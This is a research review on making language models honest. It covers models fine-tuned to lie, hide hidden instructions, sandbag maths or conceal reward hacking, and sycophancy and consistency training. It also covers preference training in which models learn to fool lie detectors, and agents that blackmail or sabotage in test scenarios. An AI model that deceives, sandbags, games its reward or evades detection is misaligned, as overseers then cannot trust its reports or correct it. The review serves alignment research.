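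## Training on written examples of honesty, tested on models that lie

Developers can also train a model on examples of honest replies, without first collecting its mistakes. Wang and colleagues did this with models that lie in five ways, using examples about unrelated subjects. The training raised the average honesty rate from 27 to 52 percent, and also prompting the trained models to be honest raised it to 65 percent.

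### Five kinds of lie

The five test settings differ in what the model lies about and why:

- **MASK:** A system prompt gives Claude Sonnet 3.7 a role with a reason to lie, such as a campaign worker who has to defend a candidate's record.
- **Harm Pressure:** Claude Sonnet 3.7 gives wrong answers to two-option questions when the user seems to want the answer for a harmful purpose.
- **Password Lock:** The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 3.7 to solve maths problems well only if the prompt contains a password. Without the password, it imitates the weaker Claude Haiku 3.5.
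- **Secret Side Constraint:** They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 3.7 to obey instructions written in a letter-shifting cipher, and to deny knowing about them.
- **Auditing:** A model based on Claude Haiku 3.5 had learned to exploit fictional flaws in the system that scored its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. It had also learned to hide this.

Wang's group ruled out any training data that depended on understanding these settings. They couldn't train on correct answers to the Harm Pressure questions, for example, or assume that they could read the cipher. They reasoned that honesty matters most where people can't check it, such as when a model knows more than people do. The rule also makes the results easier to interpret. If the training data contains no maths and the model then solves more maths problems, it must already have been able to solve them.

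Password Lock is the setting where it is least clear that the model lies, because wrong answers are its normal behaviour there. To test whether the model could recognise its wrong answers, the researchers had it write the user's next turn. Writing as the user, it called 77 percent of the wrong solutions wrong, but also 40 percent of the right ones. The model therefore seems to have recognised its errors to some extent, but not reliably.

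### Examples with and without an earlier lie

The training data had two halves. In the "goals" half, a system prompt tells the model to deceive users, a user asks whether it has deceptive goals, and the model says yes and describes them. In the "follow-up" half, the model first tells a lie, for example that a grinding noise from a car's brakes is normal. The user then asks whether that advice was honest, and the model admits that it wasn't.

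The follow-up half resembles the version of SRFT that trains only the admission turn, which transferred poorly. By Marks's argument, this data could transfer better because Claude would have kept lying under these system prompts.

The goals half, whose examples contain no earlier mistake, improved honesty more than any other dataset Wang and colleagues tried, including an equal mix of the two halves. The follow-up half was better for teaching a model to recognise lies.

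This is evidence that a model can become more honest without seeing mistakes, but the goals half had an advantage in these tests. Its examples resemble MASK, where a system prompt also gives the model a reason to deceive, and its question about deceptive goals is close to the questions in the auditing setting. The follow-up half might do better in tests where a model has already lied and a user challenges it.

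Three of the five models had been trained to lie, and any further training might have undone this. To check, the researchers also fine-tuned the models on code, ordinary instructions and web text. Honesty training clearly had a larger effect than any of these.

### Results by setting

The table shows how honest the models became. The first four figures are for the best method, which combined honesty training with an honesty prompt. The last figure is for honesty training; the comparable figure for prompting was 10 percent.

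| Setting | Who wrote the honest training replies | Honesty rate |
|---|---|---|
| MASK | The tested model, under a different instruction | Near or above 80% |
| Harm Pressure | The tested model, under a different instruction | Near or above 80% |
| Secret Side Constraint | The model that the tested model was built from | Near or above 80% |
| Password Lock | The model that the tested model was built from | 58% |
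| Auditing | A different model | 36% |

These results are harder to explain as disobedience than SRFT's, because an honest reply breaks a system prompt instruction only in MASK. Harm Pressure and Password Lock prompts contain no instruction to answer wrongly, so a model can't become honest on those tests just by ignoring its instructions.

Harm Pressure has a different weakness because the researchers kept only questions that Claude answered wrongly when the user seemed to have a harmful purpose, so its honesty rate started at zero. With only two options, almost any change to the model could turn some of those wrong answers into right ones, which makes the comparison with other kinds of fine-tuning especially important here. Wang and colleagues also prevented the model from refusing by forcing each reply to begin with an opening bracket. They leave open whether a wrong answer might be the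 better response to a harmful request when the model can't refuse.

Much of the honesty could be elicited without training. The best prompting method put 128 examples from the goals data before the question. In every setting except Secret Side Constraint, the model given the best honesty prompt produced at least one honest reply in four tries more often than the honesty-trained model did in one. An auditor who can check replies could therefore sample several times instead of training the model. But a user who sees only one reply benefits more from training, which makes an honest reply more likely.

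Training the models to lie also hadn't taught them to defend their lies in every context. When the researchers quoted a model's statements back to it in a new context and asked whether they were false, its ratings separated lies from honest statements with an average score of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Honesty training and prompting raised this only to 0.88. A model that had learned to defend its lies everywhere might be much harder to make honest.

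### The effect of who wrote the replies

The score was lowest in the auditing setting, the only one where a different model wrote the honest replies. Authorship may explain this, but the setting also differs in at least three other ways: it uses a smaller model, that model was trained specifically to hide its goal, and the test covers the model's own goals instead of facts about the world. Wang and colleagues aren't sure how much the model knows about its goal, so they don't know the highest achievable score.

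The contrast therefore can't show that replies from another model work worse. If anything, it shows that they can work, since the auditing setting had one of honesty training's largest leads over prompting even though the trained model had written none of the data. A clean test would have Haiku 3.5 answer the same prompts under the same honesty instruction, then train one copy of the auditing model on Haiku's replies and another on Sonnet's.

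In the SRFT tests the model could read its objective in the prompt, but the auditing model had learned its objective through training. After honesty training, and with an honesty prompt, it sometimes listed real habits that weren't mentioned in the conversation, such as recommending chocolate in recipes and adding population figures when it mentioned countries. It had also trained on documents describing these flaws, so it may have been recalling those documents rather than observing its own behaviour.

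### Values in another model's text

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* comes closer to comparing writers directly. It tested Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B on 90 questions about subjects that Chinese developers train their models to avoid or misrepresent, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Without being trained to lie for the experiment, the models usually gave false or evasive answers, but they sometimes gave true ones, so they had at least some of the knowledge.

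The researchers compiled more than 1,500 facts from the answers of an uncensored model, GPT-4.1 mini, and checked them with another model. They then measured how many of these facts the Qwen models mentioned or contradicted. The honesty training data didn't cover the censored subjects, so it couldn't have taught the models these facts. Across ten answers to each question, Qwen3-VL-8B revealed 26 percent of the facts before honesty training and 73 percent after it.

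The Qwen models' rewritten versions of Claude's goals and follow-up data generally worked better than the originals, perhaps because the wording was closer to what the Qwen models would normally write. Two other changes could have contributed:

- In the follow-up data, the Qwen model rewrote both the lie and the admission, so the benefit could have come from either.
- In the goals data for Qwen3-32B, the researchers kept only prompts to which the model would have replied dishonestly, which Marks's argument predicts would make the data more useful.

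The goals data for Qwen3-VL-8B were the only data in which nothing but the writer of the honest reply changed. The researchers also compared the datasets on only ten questions.

The researchers adapted the best dataset for both models from *Split Personality Training*, in which Qwen3-32B wrote the first answers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote assessments of whether they were honest. For Qwen3-32B, this is the DAgger arrangement, with Claude as the expert. The smaller model wrote neither the answers nor the assessments. Some of the first answers were honest, and the assessments confirmed that. In Claude's follow-up data, the model always admits a lie, so a model can fit the data by confessing every time. This difference may explain some of the best dataset's advantage.

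Surprisingly, the Qwen models became more truthful about censored subjects after training on Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers with no particular connection to honesty. The researchers suggest that the extra training undid some of the censorship, or that instruction-following data also promotes honesty.

They then had DeepSeek-V3.2, a model from another Chinese developer, write new answers to the Alpaca questions. Training on those answers left honesty close to its starting level or lowered it, which is evidence against the idea that any extra training is enough to undo the censorship. The researchers therefore also consider a third explanation, that the original answers, written by a Western model, gave the Qwen models some of its values.

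Training on text about neutral subjects could make a model answer more openly if it associates the text's style with assistants that are open. Suppose a model learned in its initial training that one style of answer usually comes from assistants that discuss politics openly. If it then learns to write recipes and emails in that style, it may also start to discuss politics more openly. A developer would see an increase in honesty, although no example had taught the model to report what it believes.

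A simpler possible explanation is that DeepSeek's answers were closer to what the Qwen models already wrote, so training on them changed the models less and left the censorship in place. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. A developer could test them by measuring how likely the original Qwen model was to write each set of answers, then comparing sets that are equally likely but come from models with different values.

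The result makes it harder to compare a model's own text with text from elsewhere. If Claude's examples make a Qwen model more truthful about Tiananmen Square, some of the improvement may come from Claude's willingness to discuss the subject. A writer's values could also reduce honesty, if the writer avoids subjects that the trained model would otherwise discuss truthfully. But values can't fully explain the Qwen results, because honesty data worked better than Alpaca, and honesty data that the Qwen models had rewritten worked better than Claude's.

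Language models wrote the honest replies in all of these experiments, so the results don't directly show how well examples written by people would work. People would also bring their own values to the text, and the mismatch in knowledge that Gao described could be larger.

### A model with nothing to confess

*Split Personality Training* tests more directly whether it matters who made the mistake. After a model answers, the researchers switch on an adapter they trained to review the answer and mark it "pass" or "fail". The model under study writes the answers in the training data, sometimes under a system prompt designed to bring out a fault such as flattery. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sees both versions of the prompt and writes the reviews.

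The researchers used a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained in much the same way as the auditing model. It exploited fictional flaws in its scoring system and never admitted it. They trained one adapter on answers from the original Llama and another on answers from the misbehaving model. Claude wrote the reviews for both, so "on-policy" here refers only to the answers under review.

| Reviewer | Exploitative answers marked "fail" | Clean answers marked "pass" |
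|---|---|---|
| Misbehaving model, no adapter | 0% | 100% |
| Original Llama, no adapter | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| Misbehaving model, adapter trained on the original Llama's answers | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| Misbehaving model, adapter trained on its own answers | 96.3% | 95.6% |

The two adapters did equally well, but their training data differed in size as well as in the source of the answers. To avoid training on anything close to the test, the researchers removed four related topics, including flattery and reward hacking, from the misbehaving model's data. The remaining data had 1,961 examples on seven topics, while the other adapter had 3,153 examples. The model's own answers may therefore have been more useful per example, or both adapters may have been close to the maximum score.

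In a variant where the adapters were active only during the review, the adapter trained on the model's own answers caught 96.6 percent of the exploitative answers, and the one trained on the original Llama's answers caught 78.0 percent. The first adapter wrongly failed more of the clean answers, but its overall accuracy was higher, at 87.3 percent compared with 84.8 percent. Each adapter comes from a single training run.

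A member of the team later gave the same training to the original Llama, which had never learned to exploit the flaws and so had no exploits of its own to confess. It reached the same accuracy as the misbehaving model. Because it was judging answers that another model had written, it must have been relying on the text itself. For example, an answer that gives a country's population for no reason looks odd even to a reader who doesn't know why the figure is there.

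If a model with no hidden behaviour can learn to do equally well, the 96 percent mostly measures skill at spotting suspicious text. Learning that skill required neither the trained model's own mistakes nor any private knowledge of them. The high score had seemed to show that the model was reporting on itself, because the fictional flaws were supposed to be invisible to an outside reviewer.

The misbehaving model did have some private knowledge. It mentioned rewards in 10.8 percent of its reviews, compared with 0.5 percent for the trained original, and sometimes referred to an invented study from the documents it had trained on. In another test, the researchers asked it about its training in an otherwise empty conversation, and it listed some of its habits, such as asking German speakers for tips. That conversation contained no answer to inspect, so the model must have drawn on something it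 had learned. These examples are better evidence of self-reporting than the accuracy figures, but the researchers didn't measure how often they occur.

They tried to estimate how much the reviews depend on the model having written the answer itself. They trained Gemma-3-12B on its own answers and then swapped the system prompts, so that each answer appeared with the wrong one. Accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points. When they trained and tested Gemma on answers from Qwen3-14B, the same swap lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. They attribute the 4.7-point difference to Gemma's knowledge of its own reasoning. But the two comparisons use different answers as well as different writers. If Gemma's answers depended more on the system prompt than Qwen's did, the swap would have a larger effect even without self-knowledge.

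The adapter learned to recognise most kinds of misbehaviour from examples of other kinds, but it rarely caught invented statistics unless the training data included them. The researchers suggest that a model may not detect that a figure is invented when it writes it. If so, the invented figure is closer to an honest mistake than to a lie, and a general habit of admitting lies wouldn't reveal it.

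### Demonstrations and the reasons behind them

Wang and colleagues kept their training data away from the test settings on principle, but doing so may also be more effective. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared training data close to a test with data far from it in *Teaching Claude Why*, though they measured harmful actions instead of honesty. In their tests, an AI agent could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

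The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios similar to the tests, keeping only responses in which the model behaved well. The average rate of harmful behaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. They then generated responses with an added instruction to think about ethics or act transparently, and removed the instruction before training. With the best instruction, the rate fell to about 3 percent. The model behaved well in both sets of training examples, but in the second set it more often explained why.

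Here, Claude learned less from ordinary on-policy text than from text written under a special instruction. If Claude already behaved well in 78 percent of the training scenarios, discarding the other 22 percent removes little and leaves responses it would usually have given anyway. The KL divergence between the filtered responses and the original ones is log(1/0.78), or about 0.25. The added instruction produced explanations that Claude would probably have written less often without it, so Claude had more to learn from them.

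Training on examples less similar to the test took even less data. In these examples, a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice, so the model never has to resist temptation itself. Training on 3 million tokens of them worked as well on the test as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios close to it. It also gave a better result on a broad assessment of misbehaviour. Training on the close scenarios did not improve results on that assessment, so a model could have done well on the test and still misbehaved in other situations.

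The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. As a last step, Claude rewrote each reply using the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the rate of harmful behaviour was 19 percent, about 19 times the rate with it. Claude wrote both versions, so knowing which model wrote the data is little help in predicting how useful it will be. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that demonstrations work better when they include the reasoning behind the behaviour.

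SRFT's stock admissions don't include such reasoning. An admission that explained why a user needs to know about the error might transfer better, but nobody in these studies tried this. Results for blackmail may also not carry over to honesty.

Kutasov's group also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. In the most successful case, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. The benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness.

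Training on documents taught the content of the constitution better than training on the same information as questions and answers. The proposed reason resembles Schulman's argument about the Han Solo film, that training a model to answer with unfamiliar facts can also teach it to make up answers. A document teaches the facts without showing an assistant asserting them.

Training on documents has been less successful elsewhere. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers took a model that had not yet been through its final stages of training and trained it on documents that portray AI systems as either well or badly behaved. The documents about bad behaviour had some effect in tests that resembled them, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. In more realistic chat and agent tests, the two kinds of documents gave similar results.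 These results don't contradict *Teaching Claude Why*, because Anthropic used different documents and models, but they show that the approach isn't reliable in general.

Anthropic's researchers have also become more cautious. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions attempts by Claude and other AI systems to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. These attempts happen in long agent tasks, whereas the honesty tests described here mostly involve a single question and answer.

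## Consistency and preference training on a model's own answers

A developer can also train a model on its own ordinary answers, without collecting its mistakes or writing honest replies. Consistency training teaches a model to repeat the answer it gives to a neutral question when a user pushes for a different one. This mostly made ordinary models more resistant to pressure. In preference training, a model learns from judgements about which of two responses is better, and in some versions the model has just written those responses. This kind of preference training made a model lie more when the judge was easy to fool.

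### Repeating the unpressured answer

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user instead of saying what it takes to be true. According to earlier work cited in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), chat models drop a correct answer 10 to 80 percent of the time when asked "Are you sure?", depending on the model and the wording.

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, proposed a remedy that needs no answer key:

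1. The developer asks the model a neutral question and keeps its answer, such as "Canberra".
2. The developer adds a sentence to the question in which the user suggests an answer, such as "Sydney".
3. SFT trains the model to give the answer from step 1 to the question from step 2.

Chua and colleagues chose the suggested answer at random, so it was sometimes right. If it had always been wrong, the model could have learned to reject whatever a user suggests.

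The target is off-policy by the strict definition, because the model might not have given it under pressure. But the wording is the model's own, so training on it can give a strong learning signal while changing the model little, as with rare honest replies. If the model still outputs "Canberra" one time in five when a user insists on "Sydney", the initial gradient on that answer is 0.8, and moving all the probability to it gives a KL divergence of only 1.6 nats.

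Because neutral answers reflect belief, this method trains a model to report what it believes, which may be false. If only one answer is sampled per question, though, the example model would be trained on its own answer "Sydney" one time in ten.

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10,000 such examples. As a control, they trained it on its own answers to questions with no user suggestion. The table shows how much more often each model gave a particular wrong answer when the prompt was biased toward that answer. For "Are you sure?", it shows how often the model changed a correct answer.

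| Source of pressure | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user suggests a wrong answer | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| The user asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| The model has to explain a wrong answer placed in its own turn | 33% | 32% | 25% |
| Average of eight kinds of pressure absent from training | 43% | 38% | 27% |

In the first two rows, the control achieved about a third of the improvement, so the rest came from pairing the answers with pressure. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* suggests one reason the control might help. A model changes its answer only when the user's influence outweighs how firmly it held that answer, so extra training could make it change its answers less often just by making it hold them more firmly.

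The third row is the closest test of admitting an error, since the wrong answer is inserted into the model's own turn. The improvement there was much smaller. A model that has learned to ignore a user's suggestion doesn't automatically learn to disown a mistake that appears to be its own.

### Fresh answers and older answers

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested whether the answers have to come from the model being trained. They trained four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all made by Google, on fresh answers that each model had just written. They also trained each one on the older answers that Chua and colleagues had collected from GPT-3.5 Turbo. The table gives the share of questions on which the model resisted a user's wrong suggestion, and its accuracy on the same exam, MMLU, without suggestions:

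| Model | Resisted: before | Resisted: older answers | Resisted: fresh answers | Accuracy: before | Accuracy: older answers | Accuracy: fresh answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.8% | 61.7% | 61.0% | 52.8% | 61.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 70.3% | 80.0% | 76.9% | 77.3% | 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 64.0% | 74.0% | 65.9% | 65.3% | 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 73.0% | 79.5% | 81.4% | 79.7% | 82.3% |
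| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 81.4% | 89.2% | 90.3% | 66.4% | 89.1% |

The margins of error are about one point. Fresh answers led to more resistance than older ones on every model except the smallest, where the two tied. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the older answers lowered accuracy by almost 24 points and made the model more sycophantic.

However, the older answers came from a model that was both different and weaker. They would have contained more mistakes and worse reasoning, and SFT would have trained Gemini to repeat them regardless of what it believed. Gao described this mismatch in knowledge, which could do damage even if it didn't matter which model the wording came from.

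Weakness probably isn't the whole explanation. GPT-3.5 Turbo was probably better at exam questions than Gemma 2 2B. Gemma 2 2B still lost 8.2 points of accuracy, while the much stronger Gemma 2 27B lost none.

A second experiment used a source closer in ability to the model being trained. Irpan and colleagues trained models to resist jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request so that a model will answer it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the older replies came from its predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Neither the older replies nor fresh ones were clearly better for training. The model trained on older replies complied with 11.2 percent of harmful requests in one test, compared with 2.9 percent after training on fresh replies, but it also answered more of the harmless requests that only looked harmful (87.5 percent compared with 73.1 percent).

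In the jailbreak experiment, training on older replies left MMLU accuracy only 0.5 to 1.6 points lower than training on fresh ones across the three models tested. Much of the damage in the sycophancy experiment may therefore come from using answers from a far weaker model. Irpan and colleagues leave a cleaner comparison, using answers from another model of equal ability, for future work.

Another version uses no target text and instead trains the model's internal activity on the pressured question to match its activity on the neutral one. This worked about as well against sycophancy, with Gemma 3 27B resisting 80.1 percent of wrong suggestions. So the benefit doesn't depend on training the model to write its own words, although the target activity still comes from the model itself.

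### When the unpressured answer is wrong

Suppose a model believes that Australia's capital is Sydney and a user says it is Canberra. Consistency training teaches the model to keep saying Sydney. The reply matches its belief, but the model becomes harder to correct.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how often the model is right. Suppose a user challenges every answer and is right whenever the model is wrong, and the model abandons 20 percent of its right answers and accepts 80 percent of valid corrections. It then ends up right 80 percent of the time, whether 90 percent or 60 percent of its first answers were right. With perfect consistency, its final accuracy would be 90 percent in the first case and 60 percent in the second. At these rates, perfect consistency improves accuracy only if more than 80 percent of first answers are right. In the second case, the user's objection is good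 evidence, and ignoring it leaves the model less well informed and no more honest.

*Room to Reconsider* (2026) recommends checking for such a break-even condition before calling pushback harmful. It also reports that when replies are too short for a model to finish its reasoning, giving in to pushback and correcting its own errors behave like a single tendency to change answers, so suppressing one suppresses the other. With longer replies, the two behave differently, and self-correction becomes the larger effect.

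Many tests can't detect the problem because they start only from right answers. In *Firm or Fickle?*, for example, Li, Miao and colleagues (2025) challenged six models with eight kinds of follow-up, from "Are you sure?" to a claim of expertise, but only on questions the models had first answered correctly. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures changes both from right to wrong and from wrong to right. When the model is wrong, the user argues for the right answer with an invented citation, so a model that accepts the argument becomes more accurate for a bad reason.

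The unpressured answer can also contain the fault that the developer wants to remove. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, deliberately made models sycophantic by training them on maths dialogues in which the user's answer was always right and the model confirmed it. The models then confirmed wrong answers too. Applying Chua and colleagues' method to these models raised their rate of sycophancy by an average of 10.0 percentage points, and the version that matches internal activity raised it by 18.8. The first increase could be due to chance, since the rate fell in 7 of 20 runs, but the second is clearer because the rate fell in only 2 of 20.

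Africa and Mani say their results differ from those of Irpan and colleagues because their own models' answers to neutral questions were often already sycophantic. The sycophantic replies followed a fixed template of validation and praise, which a model could also use when the user hasn't proposed an answer, as in "What is the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21?"

In Africa and Mani's experiments, training models on their own text did not by itself increase sycophancy. Sycophancy fell by 0.7 points when models trained on one ordinary answer per prompt, but rose by 7.8 points when they revised their drafts and trained on the revisions. How a method selects or changes a model's answers can therefore affect sycophancy even when the model writes all of them.

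They also varied the source of the training answers for a model that exploited flaws in how its work was scored. Replacing up to half of the model's own answers with answers from the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reduced the exploits further, but using answers from the stronger 70-billion-parameter version made the training less effective. This result comes from one model with a different fault, but it suggests that answers from a stronger model aren't always better for training.

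### Rewarding resistance to pressure

Reinforcement learning can use the unpressured answer as a standard for scoring new replies. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, did this with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In GRPO, the current model writes several responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage A depends on how its reward R compares with the rest of the group:

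A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

Mohsin and colleagues wrote two passages of evidence for each question, supporting opposite answers, and recorded how the model answered with each passage when no one pressured it. They then added a user who claimed authority and insisted on one of the answers. The model earned more reward the closer it stayed to the unpressured answer it had given with the same evidence, so it lost reward both for giving in to the user and for ignoring a change in the evidence. The second penalty avoids one kind of stubbornness that plain consistency training can produce.

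Sycophancy fell on all the paper's measures for five models. It also fell by up to 17 points on an outside test in which the prompt suggests a wrong answer, although the training included no such prompts.

For maths and physics, the reward includes a term for factual correctness. But this term measures agreement with the model's own unpressured answer, so it can't detect errors in that answer. The model also went through SFT on its unpressured answers before RL. Both stages used the model's own text, so the results can't show whether another model's answers would have worked as well.

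In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) rewarded correct answers instead. They had a model explore many chains of reasoning after a user challenged its correct answer or stated something false. They gave each step more reward the more it reduced uncertainty about the right answer, then used RL to train the model on the stored chains. They report that truthfulness improved by 31.9 to 46.4 percent.

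An earlier version of the model wrote the stored reasoning, and the scores depended on an answer key, as in other RL with a checkable reward. The user is wrong in both kinds of training case, so the model gets no practice at accepting a valid correction. Abbasloo and Cheng's training did include valid challenges, but their model still accepted far fewer of them after training.

### Preference training with a flawed judge

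A different problem arises when the judge fails to detect some lies and prefers those answers. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies what a model learns from such a judge.

The dataset has about 65,000 prompts. Each contains some facts and a user's question, and is paired with one truthful and one deceptive response. In one prompt, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and an executive asks whether anything unusual has happened. Outside models wrote all the responses. A response counts as deceptive if it contradicts the facts in the prompt, so the test doesn't separately measure what the model believes.

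Cundy and Gleave trained a probe to detect lies from the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A simulated judge then gave each truthful response 1 point, each lie that the probe missed 2 points, and each lie that it caught −1. The judge chose between the two responses to a prompt at random, with probabilities that depended on their scores:

P(truth preferred) = exp(R_truth) / [exp(R_truth) + exp(R_lie)]

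It therefore preferred an undetected lie to the truth 73 percent of the time, but preferred the truth to a detected lie 88 percent of the time.

They compared two ways of learning from these choices. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one:

L = −log σ(β · [log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x))])

Here y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ is the rejected one, π₀ is the model before this stage, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The parameter β controls how strongly the loss ties the model to π₀. Both responses come from the fixed dataset, so the model generates no text during training.

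For GRPO, they first trained a reward model, which predicts how highly the judge would score a response. The model in training then wrote eight responses to each prompt, and GRPO maximised:

E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Both methods used the same preference data and started from the same model, which had already gone through SFT on the preferred responses. The table gives the share of deceptive responses in samples of 100, along with the rate for the original Llama model:

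| Training | Share of lies the detector caught | Deceptive responses afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, deception rose sharply to more than 85 percent once the detector caught fewer than about 70 to 75 percent of lies, whereas it rose gradually with DPO. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the DPO models lied half as often as the GRPO models on average, and never more than 65 percent of the time.

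A stronger KL penalty also kept the GRPO models more honest. With a detector that caught about 68 percent of lies, raising β from 0 to 0.5 lowered deception from as much as 95 percent to about 25 percent. The penalty helped because the starting model was already fairly honest. Raising β made little difference to DPO.

### Why exploration amplifies the judge's mistakes

GRPO samples many responses and reinforces the ones that score best, so it can find whatever a flawed judge rewards. Suppose a model tells an undetected lie one time in twenty and otherwise tells the truth. A group of eight responses has about a 34 percent chance of containing at least one such lie. If exactly one response is a lie with a reward of 2 and the other seven each get 1, the average reward is 1.125. The lie then has an advantage of about 2.6, and each truthful response has an advantage of about −0.4. Training makes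 the lie more common, so later groups contain it more often.

DPO trains on only one truthful and one deceptive response to each prompt. The model can learn from these pairs that the judge often prefers lies, but it has much less opportunity to learn which lies succeed. It therefore stays honest partly because it hasn't learned what the judge rewards. If the judge had favoured honesty, this limitation could have been a disadvantage.

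Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference mainly to whether a method trains on the model's own responses. But GRPO also scores more responses per prompt and depends on a separate reward model. When they used a more accurate reward model with GRPO, deception generally increased for the same detector, so the result also depends on how well the reward model learns the judge's mistakes. The comparison shows that DPO was safer than GRPO with a weak detector, but it doesn't show that training on outside text makes models more honest than training on their own.

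DPO can also use a model's own responses. Irpan and colleagues used the answer each model gave without pressure as the preferred response and its answer under pressure as the rejected one. This raised Gemma 2 2B's resistance to wrong suggestions from 48.9 to 72.0 percent, more than any other method, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 86.0 to 73.0 percent. Neither DPO nor the use of a model's own responses therefore guarantees a good result.

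### Changing the data but not the algorithm

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, came closer to separating the effect of the data from that of the algorithm. They repeated the experiment on Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, using a variant of GRPO and holding the KL divergence near 0.15. With a detector that caught 99 percent of lies, the rate of undetected deception fell from 34 percent in the smallest model to 14 percent in the largest.

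In one variant, the model in training wrote the truthful and deceptive responses that outside models had supplied before. Another model checked the pairs, and about 90 percent of the prompts produced a usable one. Hollinsworth and colleagues say that this data isn't strictly on-policy, because they used special prompts to elicit the lies and then filtered the results. They tried each source for training the detector and for the later training:

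| Detector's training data | Data for later training | Honesty of the 8B model | Truthful responses wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside models | Outside models | Higher | Fewest |
| The model itself | Outside models | Higher | Many more at 70B |
| Outside models | The model itself | Lower | Most |
| The model itself | The model itself | Lower | Few at 70B, unless the detector is very sensitive |

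Using its own responses in the later training made the 8-billion-parameter model less honest, whichever detector it had. At 70 billion parameters, the four versions were mostly too close to tell apart. This comparison is better evidence about the source of the data than the one between DPO and GRPO, because the algorithm stayed the same. But the outside responses were also shorter and followed instructions better, and some versions had fewer training runs.

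The experiment also can't show what would happen if the model never trained on its own responses, because much of the training was on-policy. In all four versions, the model wrote new responses during RL, and the source of the data affected only the detector, the reward model and the preceding SFT.

The source of the responses had a clearer effect on the detector's mistakes. At its most sensitive settings, a detector trained on other models' responses flagged more than half of the 8-billion-parameter model's own truthful responses. Hollinsworth and colleagues conclude that a developer who trains a model on its own text should also train the detector on that text.

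### Detectors trained on a model's own lies

A lie detector trained on a model's own lies can still do poorly on new kinds of lie. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) describes the Anthropic experiment in which models learned to classify their own lies. Fine-tuning raised the detection score of Gemma 3 models from 0.60, where 0.5 is chance, to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data. On other kinds, the score reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. The much larger Qwen3-235B scored 0.98 to 0.99 with prompting alone.

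Whether training on one kind of lie helped with another seemed to depend on how similar the two looked. Training on cases where a model denied being able to draw with text characters helped it detect deliberately bad chess moves, which also involve hiding an ability. Training on factual lies didn't help with lies told while playing a role.

Some of the training labels may also have been wrong, since about a quarter changed when GPT-5 reviewed the examples with full information about the task. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that some apparent lies were reflexes, and that playing a role may change what a model believes. A model may also be unable to tell why it gave an answer. In one setting, the model chose an option because it had a star beside it, then gave a plausible reason that didn't mention the star. If the model can't detect that the star influenced it, labelling its explanation a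 lie can't teach it to recognise its own dishonesty.

Models detected lies better when asked about "the assistant" than when asked "Did you lie?" This suggests that they relied more on reading the conversation than on private knowledge of having lied, which would reduce the advantage of training them on their own lies.

The experiment did not include a comparison with another model's lies. It also trained each detector to give a one-letter verdict, whereas Hollinsworth and colleagues used probes, which transferred somewhat better to new kinds of lie. Probes trained on MASK kept undetected deception close to the level achieved with matching data. But for Qwen models, these probes wrongly flagged more than 30 percent of truthful responses when set to catch 90 percent of lies.
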